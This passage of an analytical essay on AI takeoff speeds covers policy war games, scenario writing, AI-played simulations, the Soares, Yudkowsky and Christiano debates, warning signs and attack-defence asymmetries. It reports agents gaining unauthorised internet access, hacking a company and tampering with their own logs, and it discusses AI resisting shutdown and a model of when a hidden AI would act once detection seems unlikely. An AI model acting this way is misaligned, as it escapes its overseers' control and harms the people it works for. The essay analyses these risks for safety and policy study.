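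Beliefs about the technology mattered just as much in another scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year and an American company then says it already has AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left to act. Players who expected the first to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, recommendations depended largely on whether players thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it.

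Players in a war game bring their own models of takeoff, usually unwritten. Organisers could run the same crisis with several groups, telling one that the AI will improve as much in the next month as it did in the last year, and another that the same improvement will take a full year. If the groups' advice changes with the speed, the policy depends on the speed of takeoff, and organisers would learn this without knowing which speed is right.

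*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job and overwhelm existing safety nets. Because the organisers had given them scenarios in which AI causes profound economic disruption, their agreement is very little evidence that such disruption is coming. It is good evidence that experienced people find today's safety nets inadequate for it.

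### Acting for something cleverer than oneself

A person can't play a superintelligent AI well in a war game, because anyone who could think of the AI's moves would already be as clever as the AI. Similarly, a club chess player who pretends to be the world champion still makes a club player's moves. Leaving the AI silent, as RAND did, avoids a poor portrayal, but then the players respond to events rather than to an opponent that adapts to what they do.

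War games also run at the wrong speed. In Forethought's simulation, AIs think 30 times as fast as a person, so each copy would have the equivalent of 60 hours to consider its next step during a two-hour meeting. Slowing the clock for human players gives them time to deliberate that real officials wouldn't have, while speeding it up mostly produces confusion, which may or may not resemble that of a real takeoff.

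Smith and colleagues also kept today's institutions in their exercise. They set it 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology and geopolitics would not have changed significantly. This is sensible for finding gaps in the present government, but it excludes most of what might exist well into takeoff, such as ministers who rely on AI advisers or companies richer than the states that regulate them.

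Players' choices in these games are therefore mainly evidence of what people now expect. This evidence is somewhat useful for the beginning of a takeoff, because people much like the players will be in charge and will act on those expectations. If officials on both sides believe that the loser of an AI race will attack, each side has a reason to prepare for an attack, whether or not the belief is true. The evidence becomes weaker as AI systems make more of the decisions.

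### Plans that fail on their own terms

Games are much more reliable for finding gaps in a plan than for estimating how often leaders would cooperate. Such an estimate takes realistic players and many runs, but one run may be enough to reveal a gap, and the gap is real even if the players were amateurs or the AI was badly acted.

In the Robot Insurgency sessions, players wanted to switch off the dangerous machines but found that the government had little ability to do so. It didn't know which systems were most at risk, private companies owned most of them, and some of the manufacturers were abroad. Nobody had a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first. The people best able to analyse the AI worked for AI companies. Players in the Two Moonshots games also wanted a framework for the government to work with those companies.

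One proposed remedy was to build shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines. Some players saw that a switch operated over the network might not work once an attacker controlled the machine, and suggested physical switches instead. A remote switch fails on the plan's own assumptions, since the plan is meant for machines that an attacker has taken over. This objection requires no theory of superintelligence, because it would hold even if the AI in the exercise were quite stupid.

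A plan's success in a game is much less informative than its failure. A plan that works against a human playing an AI has passed an easy test, since a more capable AI could find weaknesses that the human missed. Organisers should therefore use games to search for faults, and give more weight to one plausible failure than to several successes.

### Writing the story down

A written scenario can provide some of the benefits of a war game without assembling a dozen people. The writer has to specify what happens next, who makes each decision and what they know at the time. This makes it harder to rely on general statements such as "the government would step in", because someone in the story must have the authority, information and time to do it.

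A scenario might include a rule that a company must wait 30 days for outside experts to review a new model before using it for research. The rule makes each cycle about 17 percent longer while models take six months to build, but more than triples its length once they take two weeks. The scenario's writer then has to decide how the company responds, perhaps by waiting, asking for an exemption or calling the new model a minor update. The writer soon notices that the rule doesn't define a minor update or say who can grant an exemption. A policymaker can fix these faults today, whether or not they expect two-week cycles.

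Scenarios are more useful when they branch. *AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge when an American company decides whether to keep using an AI that seems to be deceiving it. Everything before that decision is the same in both, so readers can see how much the writers think the decision matters. The difference between the endings is still a judgement, because nobody has observed what would follow from each choice.

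The main objection to scenarios is that adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's average answer was more than three times as high, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all.

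A takeoff scenario may have dozens of such conditions. If it has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the full story has a probability of about 11 percent, however plausible it seems. But a policy lesson rarely depends on the full story. If it depends on only two of those steps, the relevant probability is 64 percent. Authors could reduce the danger by marking the steps that their advice depends on, and by publishing a second, equally vivid scenario in which takeoff stalls or comes from an unexpected place. Adding a disclaimer to a single scenario is less likely to work, since readers tend to remember only the story.

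### When AI players would help

Games with human players take too much time and effort to repeat often. Organisers would need roughly 90 games of each version to have a good chance of detecting that a rule change raises the frequency of conflict from 30 to 50 percent. The Intelligence Rising team took almost four years to run 43 games, while AI players could finish hundreds in a day.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two imaginary nuclear powers, Red and Blue, played by AIs. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the experimenters gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the experimenters told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of its simulations.

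One explanation for such results is that language models learn from texts full of threats and deterrence theory. League and Dawson suggest that the goals written into the game may matter more, but they ran each version only a few times and say that they can't tell the explanations apart. Their game also let players describe their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu. The disagreement shows how easily the rules of a game could produce behaviour that observers then attribute to the players. Human games have the same weakness, and League and Dawson note that such games push people towards action more strongly than real life does.

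AI players seem most useful for finding out which rules drive a result. An organiser could run Intelligence Rising hundreds of times, with and without a final turn that everyone knows is final, and see whether the change makes AI teams willing to delay. If it does, that would be a good reason to repeat that one comparison with people. AI players also suit the role of a present-day AI system, such as one that advises a minister in a crisis. The player is then the same kind of system as the one it represents, so its mistakes are part of what the game should uncover.

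AI models are a poor substitute for human leaders, whose fears and loyalties they can only imitate. Nor do they solve the problem of playing a superintelligence, since their moves, like a human player's, are only guesses at what something cleverer would do. A thousand games between copies of one model would measure that model's habits very precisely, but the next model might have different ones. Organisers should at least use models from several developers and rerun the games whenever a new generation comes out.

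## Which expectations about safety and politics depend on gradual change?

Plans for making AI safe rely on expectations that nobody has formally modeled. Engineers expect to learn from the mistakes of early systems, and officials expect to have warning of problems. They formed these expectations while AI was improving gradually, and a rapid takeoff could remove the conditions that made the expectations reasonable.

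### Learning from weaker systems

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing the problems. With AI, this works only if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones and developers have time to apply what they learn.

Suppose developers need nine months to notice, understand and fix a fault. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, software becomes four times as good in that time. At ten times that pace, it becomes about a million times as good, and the fix may no longer work. But AI could also speed up repairs. If it cut the nine months to one, software would improve about fivefold before the fix was ready, even at the faster pace, which is not much more than the fourfold improvement today. Ord warns, however, that faster progress would also allow larger jumps in ability between releases, which would leave society no intermediate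 systems to learn from.

Extra time wouldn't help if the lessons learned during it were misleading. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that an AI will eventually start to work well far outside the situations in its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising them, much as people reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Its good behaviour would not extend to these new situations, a failure that Soares describes as part of a "sharp left turn".

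His reason is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons work almost everywhere. Nothing comparable pushes an AI's goals towards the ones its developers intended, since good planning helps with nearly any goal. A good planner also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't pursue its goal afterwards. Training that made a weak AI accept shutdown might therefore stop working once the AI could work this out.

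Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it did so through hunger and sexual desire. When people became able to think about reproduction directly, they didn't adopt it as their overriding goal, and they invented contraception. Someone watching early humans would have seen behaviour that served reproduction well, and could easily have wrongly predicted what humans would do later.

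This is only one case, and natural selection couldn't inspect human goals or change its methods when they went wrong. Developers can do both, and Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance, but they can correct only the faults they recognise. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. Even without a sudden turn, people would supervise a shrinking share of the work in a rapid takeoff, which would bring conditions closer to the ones Soares has in mind.

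Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance. He doesn't count an AI's good answers to moral questions as much evidence against it, and he admits that people who doubt it now will probably still doubt it when it is too late. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify those thresholds. His argument is a good reason not to treat the good behavior of today's models as proof of safety, but it is of little use to developers trying to judge whether they are making progress.

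### One critical attempt

Yudkowsky argues that people have to succeed the first time they run an AI capable of defeating them, because after a failure nobody could try again. Rocket engineers, by contrast, could lose many rockets before they put anyone on board. An irreversible failure can happen only once, almost by definition, so the dispute is about how closely earlier attempts would resemble the critical one.

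Christiano expects the AI systems that come just before an incredibly intelligent one to resemble it closely. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone can build such an AI, someone can build a slightly worse one with almost as large an effect. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that merely transformed the world, and make enormous profits for those six months.

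He also turned the argument into a forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. If he is right, companies and governments would have several years of practice with powerful AI before they faced anything much stronger. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

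When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that one can always find precursors, but he denied that an earlier design with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. For instance, nobody ran a cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin.

He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold if each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, and grows about 22,000-fold if each is 1.001 times as large, so a tiny difference determines whether it runs away. But 10,000 generations of neutrons can pass in seconds or less, while a new generation of AI takes months to train. In the standard growth model, returns to research effort just below and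 just above 1 produce very similar progress for more than a year. The comparison is therefore only persuasive if the AI feedback loop also becomes very short.

Yudkowsky's example of concealment doesn't depend on speed. An AI that can hide most of what it does from its operators will behave well, because it would probably get caught. An AI that is confident of hiding everything may act. In a simple version, an AI with harmful aims gains *G* if it acts undetected and loses *L* if people catch it. If its chance of escaping detection is *p*, acting pays when

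*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If *L* is 99 times *G*, acting is worthwhile only when *p* is above 99 percent. As the AI gets better at hiding, *p* could rise smoothly from 90 to 98 percent without changing its behaviour, but at 99.5 percent the AI would act. This is a serious problem for learning by trial and error, because the earlier systems would behave well for a reason that later stops applying. Developers can partly get round it by giving a weaker AI fake opportunities to misbehave unseen, as long as the AI can't tell they are fake.

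### How Christiano's dates have changed

Christiano's expectations about timing have changed a great deal. An older interview by Patel, *Paul Christiano*, described his timelines as relatively modest, at 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in a new interview also titled *Paul Christiano*, that he saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if companies go ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and nobody, including the American president, can stop them (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

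These dates make his economic forecast look doubtful. If superintelligence arrived within a year and world output doubled the year after, no four-year doubling would have come first. In 2021, Yudkowsky had similarly predicted that output would stay on its usual trend until the world ended abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption would keep AI out of most of the economy.

Christiano's expectation about AI research has held up much better. AI was noticeably speeding up research in 2026, well before it could do all of the research. Progress in the laboratory can therefore be continuous even if the rest of society never gets the years of practice that Christiano predicted in 2018.

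Developers most need to know whether methods that work on today's models will still work on much stronger ones. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working beyond human level. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Continuity gives researchers a chance to learn from weaker systems, but they need enough time between systems to use it.

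### Warning signs

People who favour waiting before they restrict AI often expect a clear warning first. For waiting to work, AI systems must misbehave visibly before they become too dangerous, and someone with authority must find out, recognise the danger and respond in time.

Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is good evidence against the idea that AI will always behave well until it can win. It is weaker evidence about more careful systems, because an AI that chose to wait would not cause such an incident.

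Misuse by people also gives more warning in some fields than in others. Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* reports Mowshowitz's view that cyberattacks begin with poorly defended targets and escalate, which gives defenders some notice. An engineered virus may give no such notice, because it either can sustain a pandemic or can't. Language models would also give no warning of the different kind of AI that *Foom & Doom 1* predicts will emerge suddenly into "an utterly unprepared world".

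Even when there are signs, outsiders may not see them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding and research for internal use. The most common reasons were that releasing them would help competitors and that scarce chips would be worth more in research than in serving customers. Others expected public release, because companies have to show investors growing revenue. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part, so the proportions are rough, but both pressures are real. A faster takeoff would probably strengthen the case for secrecy, since each month of exclusive use would be worth more.

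People also respond slowly to evidence they can see. Mowshowitz complains that many people who follow AI closely shortened their forecasts only after METR's report on Anthropic, when the companies' own statements should have persuaded them months earlier. Governments must also follow formal procedures, which take time. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay may have been due to a requirement to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is today, a delay like that would allow about ten months of progress at today's pace.

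The vaccine is also an example of institutions moving much faster than usual, partly because they knew what they were waiting for and what they would do when it came. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments do the same for AI by preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence arrives. This removes the months of argument about how to respond, which may be the largest part of the delay. The approach still depends on companies reporting what happens inside them, and on officials choosing triggers that an AI would set off early enough.

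### What a three-month lead is worth

In ordinary competition, a company three months behind the leader is still close. But at ten times today's pace, three months brings as much progress as 30 months does now. The table assumes that software quality doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace and that the rival follows the same path as the leader.

| Pace compared with today | Three months' progress, measured at today's pace | Leader's software compared with a rival three months behind | Leader's software compared with a rival one month behind |
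|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 3 months | 1.6 times as good | 1.2 times |
| 3 times | 9 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 30 months | about 100 times | 4.7 times |
| 30 times | 90 months | about 1 million times | about 100 times |

These ratios don't measure power. The rival will reach the leader's present level three months later, so the lead is decisive only if the leader can do something lasting with it in that time. Nobody could build a new navy in three months, but Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. If progress levels off at some ceiling, the rival catches up.

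The rival may also catch up by copying. It could steal the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or train its own model on the answers the leader's model gives, a technique called distillation. Knowledge also spreads when employees change jobs or talk to outsiders. If copying keeps the rival one month behind instead of three, the leader's advantage at ten times today's pace falls from about 100-fold to 4.7-fold. Chan and colleagues accept that this kind of spread could help preserve checks on power.

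This is a good reply, but it works only if copying speeds up as well. If the rival steals one model and then needs a year to steal the next, the gap soon opens again. Rivals can't train on the answers of a company's best model if the company keeps that model internal. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can also run only a tenth as many copies of a stolen AI researcher.

Copying prevents a single winner from taking everything, but it also makes it harder for a careful leader to slow down. Christiano expects that a company which built a very powerful AI and then delayed its use might well lose the model or its methods to thieves, so the delay would achieve little. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Anyone who relies on a lead to allow time for extra safety work has to assume that the lead is secure, so they can't also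 rely on rivals to limit the leader.

### Institutions and slow adoption

Electricity and the internet took decades to spread, and laws, professions and businesses changed along the way. Many people expect the same of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI capabilities will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

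Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. They start from this delay and ask how testing could become faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, so their argument doesn't depend on AI itself progressing slowly.

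Much of the delay in adopting AI would remain even in a rapid takeoff. A drug trial that follows patients for two years would still take two years, however capable its designers were. But slow adoption guarantees time to adapt only if the effects of AI come through adoption. AI research doesn't depend on changes in hospitals or courts, and AI companies were quick to hand most of their own coding to AI. A cyberattack that uses AI can also harm victims who haven't adopted it.

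Slow adoption can even make adaptation harder. Suppose a government department uses AI that is five years old. At today's pace, the newest systems are five years of progress ahead of what its staff have used. If progress becomes ten times faster and the delay stays the same, the gap will eventually equal fifty years of progress at today's pace. The department's rules may suit the AI it uses but be useless for the newest systems, which it also has to worry about. Yudkowsky largely agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that institutions slow adoption, but he concludes that society will be unprepared, while they see institutions as a source of stability.

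The right conclusion depends on whether an AI, or the people who control it, could do great harm without cooperation from the rest of society. Kapoor and colleagues don't rely only on slow adoption. They expect capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to become more resilient, or better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. That advice is useful at any speed of AI progress, but organisations would need to follow it before takeoff, because resilience depends on the slow human changes they describe.

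### Attack, defence and uneven acceleration

If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technological progress can speed up while human thought and institutions do not, which amounts to slowing people down. They compare this to a century in which technology advanced as it really did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

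Some kinds of research would also speed up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. This could undermine the common expectation that defence will keep up with attack, because the two can depend on different kinds of work.

Chan and colleagues use viruses and vaccines as an example. AI could speed up the design of both. A virus then copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Suppose a new artificial virus appears every 24 months, and a vaccine takes three months to design and nine to produce and deliver. Each vaccine is ready a year before the next virus. If AI makes all the design work ten times faster, a new virus appears every 2.4 months.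 The vaccine takes 9.3 months, because only the first three months have shrunk, and three more viruses appear before it is ready. (These numbers are invented, and attackers would also face slow steps, such as growing a virus and testing it.)

In mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity, AI can speed up attack and defence together, so the expectation is more likely to hold. But people still have to install the fixes on hospital computers and old industrial equipment, and a company may be unwilling to update a machine that has to keep running. AI could also help defenders more than attackers, for example by finding and fixing faults before a program is released.

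Defenders can try to complete slow steps in advance. They can't manufacture a vaccine for an unknown virus, but they can store protective equipment and improve ventilation, which work against many viruses. The order of inventions also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that the mismatch would get worse if AI becomes capable in biology before there are adequate safeguards against misuse.

AI safety has a similar imbalance. Ord lists technical safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's understanding among the things that capabilities could outrun. AI could do much of the safety research, but people still have to decide whether to trust the results, and that takes human time. So a developer who expects automated safety research to keep pace with capabilities is assuming that checking it will speed up too.

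### What holds at any speed

Making physical things, such as chips in a factory, should take as long as it does now at least through the early part of a takeoff. This expectation is safer the shorter the takeoff is. If a chip factory takes three years to build, new factories could change who has the most computing power during a ten-year takeoff. But a factory begun during a ten-month takeoff would not be finished before the takeoff ended, so the chips that matter would come from factories that already exist. AI could eventually design faster ways to build, but people would first have to build the machines that use them.

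The speed of human thought also limits how fast governments can decide. Advisers, including AI ones, can prepare options faster, but a cabinet still has to understand the options and agree. Any plan that needs several governments to negotiate during takeoff should allow about as much time as negotiations take now, unless the governments let AI systems negotiate for them.

Rivals' incentives also carry over to a rapid takeoff, because a government can fear an enemy's decisive advantage however long that advantage takes to build. A rapid takeoff would probably strengthen the fear, since the gap could be larger and there would be less time to close it by ordinary means. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action. This expectation holds only if people still make the decisions and know roughly how far ahead the enemy is. A government that didn't know a takeoff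 had begun would have the same fears but no reason to act on them yet.

Soares's point about shutdown also doesn't depend on speed. But speed does change how many chances people get to discover, while they can still shut an AI down, that it would resist.
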